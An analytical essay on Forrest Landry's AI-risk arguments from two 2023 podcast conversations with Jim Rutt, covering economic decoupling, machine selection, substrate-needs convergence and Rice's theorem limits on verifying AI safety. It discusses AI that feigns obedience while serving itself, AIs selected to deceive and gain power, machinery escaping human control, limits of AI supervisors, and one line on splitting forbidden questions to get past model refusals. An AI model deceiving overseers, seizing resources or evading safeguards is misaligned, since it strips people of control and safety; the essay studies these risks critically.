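# Forrest Landry's Views on AI Risk in Interviews

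## The interviews and the three categories of risk

Forrest Landry is a philosopher and engineer who argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to take on any task a human can do, would eventually end all life on Earth, including humans. Most warnings about AGI concern a machine that becomes far more intelligent than people and pursues some goal at their expense. Landry accepts that danger and adds a slower one, in which machinery that maintains and reproduces itself gradually changes the planet to suit machines until life can't survive there. This could happen even if the machines stayed rather stupid. Landry thinks no engineering could prevent it, so the only protection is not to build AGI. Landry explained the argument in two long podcast conversations with Jim Rutt in March 2023.

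Landry came to the subject from outside the AI field. A biographical page, *Forrest Landry*, describes a childhood of woodworking in rural Maine, followed by a career designing software systems and the founding of Magic Flight, which makes portable vaporizers. In *Forrest Landry*, a page for the Ronin Institute, Landry lists three research interests: the effect of product design on culture and ecology, the boundary between the organic and the inorganic, and governance. The interest in ecology matters most here because Landry thinks of AGI as the last ecological hazard. Rutt comes from business and technology. Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023) introduces Rutt as a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre, and a former chief executive of the internet company Network Solutions.

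The conversation in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* took place on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Rutt had read only bits of the accompanying paper and was marvelling at the model's exam scores, such as the 90th percentile on a bar exam. He and Landry spoke again 17 days later, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, which came out on 4 April. By then Rutt had written four programs that used GPT-4. Landry had already appeared on the show at least five times before these interviews, to discuss subjects such as metaphysics and the organisation of small groups. The show describes both transcripts as rough and unrevised, so their exact wording may be unreliable.

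Few people in AI safety knew of Landry before Remmelt Ellen, who ran research programmes in the field, took up his work. Ellen had read a draft and disliked its ambiguity and its author's confidence, but could not dismiss it. Ellen kept putting other work first until a mutual contact, who also had doubts, encouraged Ellen to start summarising the arguments for LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Landry then spent three hours on a call answering questions. Some answers made sense to Ellen, but others were full of unfamiliar terms that Landry seemed to define in terms of each other. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a forum discussion, Ellen counts ten or more attempts at a summary. The interviews are somewhat easier to follow because Rutt keeps stopping Landry to ask for a plain explanation.

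### The basic terms

Narrow AI works within one domain. Landry's examples are a program that answers medical questions and a robot that operates only on one factory floor. AGI responds across many domains and can be given almost any task a human could. Landry says that planning a business or a war requires AGI because such a plan has to deal with many different things happening at once.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is somewhat blurry. On the day GPT-4 was released, Landry told Rutt that it was already general in a sense because it handled images as well as text. Rutt prefers to put language models in a class in between. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*, a later episode in which Vance Crowe interviews him, he calls them "broad AI", meaning one technology with many uses that falls short of AGI. Some of the examples Landry and Rutt give of the harm people could do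 with narrow AI therefore involve systems that Landry's own definition might class as general.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The usual illustration is a machine that turns the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips because its owner told it to make them. Landry argues that doing anything takes capacity, so gaining capacity helps with any goal. A military example shows the problem more clearly. If an army sends out an autonomous fighting vehicle with the instruction to win, the vehicle has to survive to do so, and it would do better still if it could make more of itself. Somebody must then tell it that the war is over, and Landry doubts that this order would carry the same authority once a thousand copies are in the field.

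Armies might build such a thing anyway because of a multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Landry presents it as the prisoner's dilemma with more players. Rutt's examples are countries that arm because their neighbours might, and commercial illustrators who must use image generators or lose clients to those who do. Both men expect such traps and ordinary market incentives to push developers from narrow AI towards AGI. Landry adds hype as a cause, and compares the hopes for AGI with early promises that the internet would spread democracy and end isolation.

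### Rutt's list and Landry's list

In the second conversation, Rutt began the discussion of danger by proposing three groups of risks, partly because he was irritated that press coverage conflated them. Landry agreed to group the risks but divided them differently.

| Rutt's category | Typical case | Landry's category |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway superintelligence | A machine designs ever smarter successors within hours and kills everyone | Instrumental convergence |
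| Bad uses of narrow AI | A police state runs on facial recognition | Inequity issues |
| AI speeding up existing races | Firms and states compete harder and do more damage | Inequity issues |
| No separate category | Self-maintaining machinery makes the planet hostile to life | Substrate-needs convergence |

Some of Landry's views don't fit neatly into the three categories. Landry allows that substrate-needs convergence, the claim that such machinery is bound to create the physical conditions it needs, may be a version of what Rutt says about races, since competition contributes to both. Landry also takes instrumental convergence seriously, but doubts the scenario in which a machine goes from slightly superhuman to godlike overnight and thinks a decade or two is more likely.

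The main disagreement between Rutt and Landry is over which risks belong together. Rutt sorts largely by intention, separating bad uses of narrow AI, which most people would agree are wrong, from the races, which do damage even if nobody intends any harm. Landry sorts by effect, and counts harm as an inequity issue wherever AI gives some people power over others or disrupts politics, culture, the economy or the way people make sense of events. It makes no difference to this classification whether a dictator intended the harm or a factory owner only wanted lower costs. Landry therefore puts misuse and job losses in the same category, which few other lists of AI risks would do.

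### Surveillance, persuasion and weapons

Rutt's main example of misuse is the surveillance state emerging in China. It takes nothing close to AGI to recognise faces, track everyone's location, and send an officer to harass someone whom an algorithm gives a 25% chance of joining a demonstration. His next example is persuasion. Advertisers have tried for about a century to write copy that people cannot resist, and Rutt thought a language model built for the purpose might do it, though he wasn't sure it was possible. In the first conversation, he also imagined a religious fraudster using GPT-4 to win converts around the world in one summer.

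About a year later, Rutt's list had grown to at least eight risks. The section on misuse in The Jim Rutt Show's EP 231 covers political propaganda tailored to each voter, a fake video of a finance chief that persuaded an employee to wire company money, and the chance of a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Rutt grants that companies try to block such requests, but says a determined user can break a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts and combine the answers by hand.

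Both men worry about autonomous tanks. Rutt expected them to be feasible within ten years and said they are probably simpler than self-driving cars, because their builders don't care whether they run people over. Landry agreed that having fewer constraints on the machine's behaviour makes the problem easier.

Landry classes all of this as weaponry, which he defines very broadly as any process in which a person uses a causal system to suppress someone else's choices. A search engine can qualify, because its results look like an answer to the user's query while their order may favour whoever paid for placement. Such hidden corruption is easier when people can't see how a system works, and Landry thinks the opportunity for it grows without limit as AI becomes harder to understand. The definition identifies something that advertising and policing have in common, but it is too broad to help much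 in deciding what to forbid, since it covers almost any tool that one person controls and another depends on.

Landry does not oppose narrow AI as such. He considers translation and transcription worthwhile, as well as systems that help doctors know more about what can go wrong in a body.

### A hazard to civilisation

When Rutt asked whether regulators should focus on misuse or on AGI, Landry distinguished hazards to civilisation from existential risks. He placed narrow AI in the first group, saying it could bring severe social chaos within 20 or 30 years, or conceivably by the following summer. An existential risk, for Landry, is one that ends humanity and any capacity to build a civilisation again. He argued that civilisations come and go and that people who survive a collapse might do better next time, but that after AGI neither humans nor any other creature would get another chance.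 Landry did not think this forced a choice between the two problems, but he made it plain that AGI matters more.

Landry's distinction depends on whether people could recover, and it is hard to defend the claim that they always could after a disaster with narrow AI. Landry gives a counterexample in EP 183 of The Jim Rutt Show, while discussing whether enough suffering would make people rise up. Under a totalitarian state like the one in *1984*, they might rise up too late. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If surveillance with narrow AI could make a tyranny permanent, that tyranny would also count as one. Engineered diseases raise a similar doubt about recovery. The distinction works for the cases Landry has in mind, such as economic breakdown or a corrupted election, but it seems too optimistic about recovery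 from the worst ones.

### Economic decoupling

The longest-running inequity issue is economic. Landry distinguishes three markets: one for physical labour, one for intelligence and creativity, and one for reproduction, by which Landry means the demand for what people need to raise families. In physical labour, machines are already stronger and more durable than people, and a factory owner will tend to prefer a robot because it brings fewer legal complications and does not need a comfortable building. In intelligence, language models had only begun to compete, but Landry thought people might have little role left within ten years. In reproduction, people never had anything to sell to machines, because machines have no use for human families.

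The economic value of a human being therefore falls towards zero. Landry calls the result economic decoupling, in which the machine economy separates from human labour and welfare and can grow while most people get poorer.

Landry's argument requires only that human work may come to earn less than the cost of supporting a person, not that it becomes worthless. The principle of comparative advantage, which many economists would raise as an objection, does not rule this out. It correctly implies that people can still have useful work when machines are better at everything, because scarce machines are best used where their advantage is greatest, leaving the remaining tasks to people. But it does not guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to live on. Farmers kept far fewer horses once they had tractors, even though horses were still better at a few jobs.

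Landry argues that the rich eventually lose out too. For a while a very small elite benefits, because advanced technology takes so much capital that only the top tenth of a per cent can fully exploit it. The problem is succession. Landry imagines an Elon Musk III who rules the United States and has to decide how much to teach Elon Musk IV about running the machinery. An heir who understands it could seize power, so the ruler teaches too little, and over some generations even the elite lose control.

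This argument is thin as it stands. Many dynasties have trained their heirs well, frightened or not, and those that failed generally lost power to other people. A ruler can also govern through experts. The argument would be stronger if the experts were machines, because an ignorant ruler would then have no human left who understood the system. Landry comes closer to this in the second conversation, which distinguishes the intentions of the owners who give instructions, those that developers and training data have left in the machine, and those of the public. Landry predicts that owners will believe for a time that they are in charge while control in fact accumulates in the machine. But Landry bases that prediction on substrate-needs convergence, so it cannot serve as separate evidence for it.

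#### Could automation set people free?

Rutt did not assume that the end of paid work would be a disaster. If machines could provide everything, people might spend their time singing, eating, drinking and playing the banjo. This idea is called "fully automated luxury communism", from the title of a book by Aaron Bastani. Rutt wondered whether the problem of getting enough to live on, which has driven all of life so far, might go away.

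Landry answered with the example of the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought machinery in the early nineteenth century. Promoters of the machines had promised leisure for everybody, but the proceeds went to the factory owners, whom the workers ended up serving. Landry sees AI as similar and perhaps worse, since companies train it on text that billions of people produced for common use and then charge for the result.

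The history provides about half of the support Landry's argument needs. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, so two generations of workers saw little of the gain. Wages caught up after 1840 because employers still needed workers, but under economic decoupling employers no longer need them.

Rutt replied differently, saying that Landry had assumed capitalism, whereas luxury communism supposes that society owns the machines. In Rutt's account, central planning failed in the twentieth century because no planner could work out what to produce, how much of it and for whom, a problem the economist Ludwig von Mises described in the 1920s. AI might now be able to make those calculations.

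Landry disagreed with this diagnosis. He argued that a planner can calculate perfectly and still not know what people value, and that an inventive person can manipulate the inputs to any fixed system of rules so that the outputs favour them. Rutt called this a straw man. He said people would set the goals through some social process, such as the amounts of clothing and food for the coming month, and the AI would only coordinate. Landry asked how he would solve the principal-agent problem. A principal who hands a task to an agent has to know that the agent is not secretly serving itself, and a machine in charge of all production could look obedient for a long time. Rutt proposed watching it closely and intervening when it strayed. Landry replied that whoever watches the machine also has power, which raises the same question of whom they serve.

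Landry is using two arguments of unequal strength here. The first is that owners, officials or overseers will bend the system to their own ends. It needs no new assumptions about AI, and Rutt never really refuted it. But it is an argument for better institutions, and Rutt was quick to say that institutions are recent inventions which people can redesign. The second argument, about machines, needs a system with something like interests of its own. Minutes later Rutt said that agency was unlikely to arise from the language models of the day, and Landry agreed. The case against even a well-run luxury communism therefore depends on the argument that machinery acquires needs whatever its designers intend.

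#### Evidence from jobs

Employment is a partial test of the claim that people are losing their economic value. In the second conversation, Landry already pointed to artists and recently laid-off technology workers as people whose economic position had worsened. The artists fit the argument because image generators compete with them directly. The layoffs are weaker evidence because ChatGPT was then only four months old and many technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

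Physical labour fits Landry's argument less well. Builders, cleaners and nurses still earn their living in a market that machines were supposed to have won already, because their work takes more than strength and durability. A few years of figures cannot confirm or refute the claim that a value tends to zero over generations. Landry's remark about ten years is easier to test, and that period ends in 2033.

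#### Gradual disempowerment

Landry is no longer alone in worrying that people could lose control without any machine revolt. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. Once AI can fill most of those roles, there will be much less pressure on institutions to do what people want. Voting and consumer choice would remain, but a state that draws its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to shape law and opinion. As each system becomes less responsive to people, the others become harder to correct.

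This argument is very close to economic decoupling, but better worked out. Kulveit and colleagues explain how the loss of economic value leads to a loss of political power, a step that Landry mostly assumes. Their explanation doesn't depend on a story about a ruler's heirs or on a hostile machine. They also claim less than Landry, who regards the outcome as certain once the process is under way. They present disempowerment as a serious risk that nobody yet has a good plan for, and suggest measuring human influence and finding ways to strengthen it.

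Landry differs most from Kulveit and colleagues over what the catastrophe is. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence over the future to be an existential catastrophe in itself, even if people go on living for some time afterwards. Landry classes the same loss under inequity issues and sees it as removing a limit on technology. As long as the economy needs people, it has to keep the world habitable for them, but once it stops needing them, very little holds back technology that produces more technology for its own sake.

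## Why machines would come to serve their own material needs

Substrate-needs convergence is Landry's account of what technology does once people no longer hold it back. The substrate is the chips, cables and steel that machines are made of, and the plants that produce more of them. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory on the Alignment Forum, limits it to AI systems comprehensive enough to form a machine ecosystem that needs no people. No such system exists. Today's data centres would soon fail without technicians, spare parts and power station operators, so much of the argument concerns how machines would stop depending on people.

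### The steps

Landry gave the argument in pieces during the first conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, and Rutt restated it several times to check that he had understood. In order, it goes like this:

1. Hardware wears out. Parts corrode and break, so machinery lasts only if someone or something repairs and replaces it.
2. Replacements differ from the originals. An engineer who is tired of changing a corroded part will fit one that corrodes less or does more.
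3. Designs that persist and expand become more common, while the others disappear.
4. Engineers and markets drive this selection at first. Firms want to outsell their rivals, and armies want to outgun theirs.
5. Automation removes people from one loop after another, until machines make, repair and design other machines.
6. Automated production then carries on the selection, with nobody left in the process who would object to the results.
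7. The surroundings change to suit the machinery, because changes that help it last or spread tend to accumulate. Life needs different surroundings and dies out.

Some people leave the loops willingly. Rutt, for example, said he would rather sit on a beach with a cigar than shovel muck if a robot could do it. Skills also fade, because nobody will pay to train for work that a machine already does. People can also contaminate the work. Chip plants have to keep dust and moisture off the silicon, and the human body sheds both, so more and more of the work happens by remote control.

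### Selection without a goal

Rutt couldn't see at first why a language model would try to preserve itself or grow. The models he had in mind passed data through a network from input to output, and he saw nothing in that process that could want anything. Landry agreed, but said the first living cells had no plan to reproduce either. Rutt objected that plenty of early cells probably couldn't reproduce, and Landry answered that those cells are no longer around.

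The machines therefore don't need a conscious goal, just as a bird doesn't need to know why it builds a nest. Landry said they could be a tenth as intelligent as people and still have the structure needed to maintain and reproduce themselves. A bulldozer has no intelligence, yet no animal can stop one. Landry expects people to hand over control across two or three generations, too slowly to notice how much they have given up.

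In instrumental convergence, a machine seeks resources and survival because they serve its goal. In Landry's process, selection among many designs produces this behaviour, without any machine having to reason its way to it. A harmless goal would therefore address the first danger but not the second. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory that Ellen helped to edit, starts with a superintelligence that has good goals. Its parts still change through new code, repairs and new connections, and some changes favour growth. The system suppresses most of these, much as an immune system kills most cancerous cells, but a few get through and multiply. The summary claims only that this is plausible, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would control its parts better or worse than a body does.

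Landry thinks each process makes the other worse. The slow one maintains and expands the machinery, so every year brings another chance that some machine will start seizing resources. A machine that did so would speed up the slow process. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to slightly more than 99.99% over a thousand years, which is close to Landry's own estimate of the total risk. But people might learn to reduce the risk, in which case the yearly figures would not compound this way.

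### Ten thousand machines

Rutt tested his understanding with an example in which 10,000 early AGIs exist in 2050 and only a few of them tend to grow and develop themselves. He suggested that those few would dominate by 2100. Landry said that this was the argument.

Rutt gave no growth rate, but suppose that ten of the systems are of a kind whose number grows by 20% a year, while the number of others stays at 9,990. After *t* years there are 10 × 1.2^*t* of the growing kind.

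| Years | Growing systems | Constant systems | Growing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 383 | 9,990 | 3.7% |
| 38 | 10,207 | 9,990 | 50.5% |
| 50 | 91,004 | 9,990 | 90.1% |

The growing systems are still a tiny share of the total after 20 years but nearly all of it after 50. This fits Landry's worry that people would notice too late. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 5% a year, the growing systems make up about 1% of the total after 50 years and take almost 190 years to reach 90%.

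The example also assumes that copies inherit the tendency to grow. If half the new copies lacked it, the growing kind would increase by only 10% a year and make up less than a tenth of the total after 50 years. The example assumes no cap on growth either. If there were only enough electricity, chips or customers for 1,000 growing systems, their share would stop at about 9%.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, examines these assumptions more carefully in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, since developers try many versions and build the next ones from those that succeed. Competition between companies and between armies would then favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and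 gain power.

Hendrycks and Landry agree that selection can defeat good intentions, but Hendrycks's argument makes fewer assumptions. In his account, selfish AIs would endanger people even if machines and humans thrived in the same conditions. He also thinks people can counter selection pressure by shaping the motives of AI agents, restricting what they may do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Landry would expect such measures to delay the harm at most.

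A population of machines can dominate without doing any harm. Rutt mentioned that domestic poultry make up about 80% of the world's birds by weight, and chickens became so common because people like to eat them. Similarly, as long as customers and engineers choose which machines to copy, the machines that spread will mostly be ones that people find useful, though a machine that is useful to its buyer can still harm others. Landry's conclusion holds only if human choice stops mattering, which economic decoupling is meant to explain, and if the machines require something that kills us.

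### Keeping people in the loop

Rutt proposed an international agreement to prohibit AI systems from modifying themselves and from growing except under human direction. Landry conceded that this could work in the short term, but objected that one generation of machines can influence the next by too many routes. He said every company that makes machinery is a possible route, and nobody will find them all and keep them closed forever. Rutt quickly gave up the point because he could not imagine a capitalist economy that stopped improving its products.

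In the second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt said that there were only a few hundred chip factories in the world. That fact could have supported a stronger objection, because an agreement that could control those factories would not have to monitor every workshop. The major powers would still need to cooperate, but a few hundred very large buildings are much easier to inspect than every place where a machine affects a later design.

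Rutt also proposed using the machines while keeping people in charge of design and supply chains, so that somebody could always turn them off. Landry replied that people would then be a barrier, and that barriers leak. He described a ratchet in which a company that lets its machines do slightly more gains an advantage, its rivals follow, and each leak leaves the machinery slightly better at persisting.

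Unlike a ratchet, though, industrial habits have sometimes been reversed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production fell almost to nothing. Industry had usable substitutes, which made the agreement much easier to keep. It is hard to think of a substitute for AI that would satisfy a company whose competitors still had AI.

Landry's evidence that people were already becoming less involved in the process was mostly a guess that OpenAI automated more of its tools each time it built a new GPT model. That guess has held up well. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those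 that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

AI also helps design the chips it runs on. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how the chip company AMD used OpenAI's models on its next main graphics processor. The 14% gain is in a combined measure of power, performance and chip area, and a year's worth of development took less than five months.

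These results support the claim that people are leaving the design loop, and suggest that this could take less than three generations. They provide much less evidence about mines, power stations and repairs. Landry himself says that one phone chip takes resources and coordination from something like six continents. Almost all of that still depends on people, and an AI that designs an excellent processor can't yet get it made without them.

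### Conditions that machines and life require

Landry's case for incompatibility begins with chemistry. Bodies consist mainly of a few light elements that react at room temperature, at ordinary pressure and in the presence of water. Making machines takes temperatures well above 500°C, and the more interesting processes start at about 1,500°C. Finished computers run best in conditions much colder, drier and more sterile than people would like. Landry concludes that any choice that favours the machines works against life.

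That goes too far, because a factory can keep its extreme conditions in a small space. A steel furnace is deadly inside, but people work next to it. Even a chip plant's clean room is at about office temperature, with the dangerous heat and chemicals shut inside the equipment. Different needs can also reduce conflict. Species compete less when they eat different foods, and machines have no use for most of what living things eat.

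The premise is stronger where meeting the needs of machines would change surroundings they share with people. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, for example, so machinery would often last longer in dry air without oxygen. People pay to protect equipment from the weather, rather than change the air, because they need the air themselves. A self-sufficient machine economy would not have that reason to leave the atmosphere alone, although painting the machinery might still take fewer resources than changing the atmosphere. Selection would favour whichever method worked better for the machinery, and Landry gives no calculation to show that changing the atmosphere would work better.

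Landry relies on a general claim that technology is toxic. A body becomes ill when it has too little of something, such as an essential mineral, or too much, such as lead. Technology causes both kinds of harm because it takes materials from one place, builds them into products and leaves them in another, often a landfill, whereas ecosystems cycle them. Landry therefore wants people to use neither too much technology nor too little, and he regards AGI as the worst case of this toxicity.

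Mining and pollution fit this description. Landry weakens the argument by adding that neural networks are linear too, since many of their equations are. A linear equation is unrelated to a one-way flow of copper, and neural networks also depend on nonlinear steps. Factories can also recycle, and life has not always recycled its own waste. More than two billion years ago, microbes began filling the air with oxygen, a waste product that was poisonous to many organisms of the time. This changed the whole planet, though nothing intended it. It is probably the best precedent for what Landry fears, but it also counts against the prediction that everything would die, because organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in our intestines.

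Landry says machines would displace people as people have displaced animals. Rutt agreed that wild mammals are down to about 5 or 6% of all mammals by weight, but added that bacteria, trees and grass still outweigh humans. By this comparison, a machine economy could easily wipe out humanity and most large animals, but wiping out microbes would take something more.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives a better reason to expect machines to be worse than human industry. People have some hope of restraining industry because they would die without a living world, and local disasters remind them of it. Machines on a different substrate would not have that reason for restraint. According to the summary, sceptics should therefore explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits indefinitely. That is fair, but anyone who predicts the death of every organism also has to explain how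 the process would reach all of them.

Landry gives only a rough timeline. He expects little visible effect within a few years or even decades, but serious effects over a hundred years or so. Within a thousand years, he thinks it very likely that toxicity will reach levels no cellular life could withstand. He says one can calculate something about these trends, but gives no calculation apart from one example about energy.

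### Land and energy

Rutt was not convinced that computers would ever do that much environmental damage. He said farming has done most of the damage so far, followed at a distance by roads and cities. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and all its data centres into 1,000, and that they would take far more than a century to cover a significant part of the Earth.

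Landry answered that cities take up little room too, and that most farmland exists to feed them. A fair count would include the mines and chemical works that a chip factory needs, as well as pollution, which spreads beyond the factory. Rutt's figure of a century also depends on the growth rate. A thousand square miles is less than a fifty-thousandth of the world's land, but if that area grew by 6.6% a year, it would reach 1% of the land in 100 years. That rate is not extraordinary for a young industry, but sustaining it for a century would be. Past evidence supports Rutt's view that farming matters far more, but it can't settle what happens after a long period of unchecked growth.

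Landry also said that if energy use keeps growing at its historical rate, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in well under 400 years. The best-known calculation of this kind is by Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, Murphy estimates that American energy use has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. He uses a lower rate of 2.3% for the world, which means roughly a tenfold increase every century. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he says that water on the Earth's surface would boil in a little over 400 years, and that the Earth would reach the Sun's surface temperature in 1,000. Landry seems to have conflated these two results.

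The arithmetic is easy to check:

- People now use about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. After 400 years of growth at 2.3%, the figure is about 180,000 terawatts, or one and a half times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.
- The planet would then have to radiate about 2.5 times as much heat as it does now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by a factor of about 1.25, from 288 kelvin to 360. That is nearly 90°C, and water would boil about ten years later.
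- The Sun's surface is about twenty times as hot as the Earth's, so matching it means radiating about 160,000 times as much heat as now. At the same growth rate this takes just over 900 years. To get there in 400, energy use would have to grow by more than 5% a year.

The mistake matters little, because a boiling planet would already kill everyone on it. Murphy calls the calculation's assumptions deeply flawed and says that this is the point, because it shows that growth at such rates has to stop. Landry partly agrees, and says that the future can't resemble the past. On that reading, the calculation doesn't predict a boiling planet. It leaves open whether growth stops early, because people choose to stop it, or late, because the surroundings have become too hot for the machinery. Many chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so if growth stopped only when the machinery overheated,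 it would stop too late for us.

Rutt wanted people to set the limit first. He suggested capping continuous energy use at 4,000 watts per person, about the level in Portugal, which allows a pleasant life. For eight billion people that comes to 32 terawatts, around 60% more than the world uses now. The direct heat from it would be a tiny fraction of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so the cap, if it held, would rule out the runaway heating that Landry described. Rutt admitted that getting everyone to agree would be a collective action problem, and Landry replied that people's real leverage is their ability to make such choices together. The cap would also have to count energy that machines use to supply other machines, and governments would need to impose it while they could still enforce it against the machines' owners.

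## Whether engineering could keep AGI safe

A cap on energy use would limit machines from outside. Engineers might instead try to build AGI that stayed safe by design, however strongly selection favoured machinery that spreads. Landry thinks mathematics and physics make this impossible, and that only a collective choice by people could help.

### Five conditions

Landry told Rutt that making an AI system safe with an algorithm would require five things:

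1. Know the inputs the system will receive.
2. Have a model of what happens inside it.
3. Use the model to predict its outputs.
4. Judge those outputs against a standard of safety.
5. Block the inputs or outputs that fail.

Landry holds that all five conditions are necessary and that engineers can't meet any of them well enough. In the first conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he gave reasons ranging from the limits on predicting what programs do to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. In the second, he granted that people can get a rough idea of the inputs and what the system might do. But aviation regulators wouldn't accept a rough idea of whether an airliner will stay up, and Landry thinks the standard should rise with the severity of the risk.

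Small chances of failure add up across the five steps. If each step worked 99% of the time and the failures were independent, all five would work together about 95% of the time. But a system can be safe without all five steps working, because a good constraint can make up for poor prediction. A lift, for example, has a brake that grips the rails when the car falls too fast, and it works without anyone predicting which part will break. It would be much harder to build such a brake for AGI, because AGI's usefulness comes from the many ways it can act.

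Quantum uncertainty is a weak reason for pessimism. The particles in ordinary computers also obey the uncertainty principle, but the computers add correctly because engineers leave a wide margin between a 0 and a 1. The limits on predicting what a program will do are a more serious reason.

### Rice's theorem

Landry relies most on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks. If every program is given a number, φₙ is the function that program *n* computes. This function may be partial, meaning that the program runs forever on some inputs. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* states that, for any set C of partial computable functions, if an algorithm can decide for which numbers *n* the function φₙ is in C, then C is either empty or contains every partial computable function.

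If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. Properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, are easy to check.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, which would make the answer wrong.

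Now suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever produces a harmful output. Let *b* be a program that does. The checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. To find out whether program *a* halts on input *i*, write a new program *t*. It runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then does whatever *b* does.
2. If *a* halts, *t* goes on to behave like *b* and is harmful. If *a* never halts, *t* never outputs anything and is harmless.
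3. The checker's verdict on *t* therefore reveals whether *a* halts. Since no algorithm can do this in every case, the checker can't exist.

Landry explains the theorem by comparing AI to a message from aliens. A radio telescope picks up a signal, and a security analyst has to decide whether it is safe to read. The message might act like a computer virus or prepare the way for an invasion. The analyst would like a program to check it first, but no program can do that for every possible message. Reading it would settle the question, but by then the damage might be done. Similarly, Landry says the only sure way to learn what an AI will do is to run it, which means taking the risk.

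The analyst can still refuse to read anything that isn't provably harmless. Rice's theorem allows a checker that never approves a dangerous program if it sometimes rejects a safe one. Developers also have more control than the analyst because they choose what to build. But they train neural networks rather than writing them line by line, and only partly understand the results, so a trained model is somewhat like a message from a stranger.

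### Building systems that people can check

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that could judge the safety of every program, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. Programmers have proved many programs correct. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Landry's. They argue that developers should start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, which would let them build an unlimited number of safe systems.

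The simplest example Melo and colleagues give is a neural network that passes data through a fixed number of layers. It always halts, so someone could in principle check all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 40-character prompt takes 320 bits, which makes about 10⁹⁶ possible prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They therefore suggest adding a second program, called a judge, that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock reply. This works with any model that is certain to halt.

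The filter moves the difficulty to Landry's fourth condition, because somebody still has to write the judge. Recognising a plan that will poison a river in thirty years is much harder than recognising a forbidden word. Melo and colleagues grant that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also point out that a model running in a loop as an agent may never stop, so they want every system to have a built-in end, which they compare to mortality. That would make it possible in principle to check the system, but wouldn't make it safe. Nor would it do much about the selection process that worries Landry, since evolution continues even though every animal dies.

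Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that an AGI would change after it was checked. A single finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will remain safe after the next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but adds that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe.

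This is closer to Landry's worry than Rice's theorem alone because it deals with change over time. But the conclusion is still too broad, because the proof assumes a method of rewriting that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Developers could instead accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. The system could then keep changing, though it would miss any improvement that couldn't be proved safe.

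Landry also says that machines can't take over the job of supervising other machines, for the same mathematical reason. Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly that a supervisor able to audit AGI would itself be AGI and need its own supervisor. This is a serious problem if the supervisor has to work out everything the machine might do, but less serious if the machine has to prove that it is safe, because a short program can check a proof that took great intelligence to find. Such a proof would still need an exact definition of safety, and nobody has one that covers everything AGI might do to the world.

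### Ten per cent aligned for ten minutes

In the second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt summed up Rice's theorem as meaning that nobody can be 100% certain about a complicated program. Landry said the theorem went further, arguing that one couldn't establish, in the general case, that a system would be even 10% aligned with human interests for even ten minutes.

Landry is right that the theorem still applies to a lower standard. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it gives safe answers to at least 10% of a fixed list of questions, because that is also a property of the program's behaviour. But this too is a limit on procedures that must work for every program, and people might still have good evidence about one particular system.

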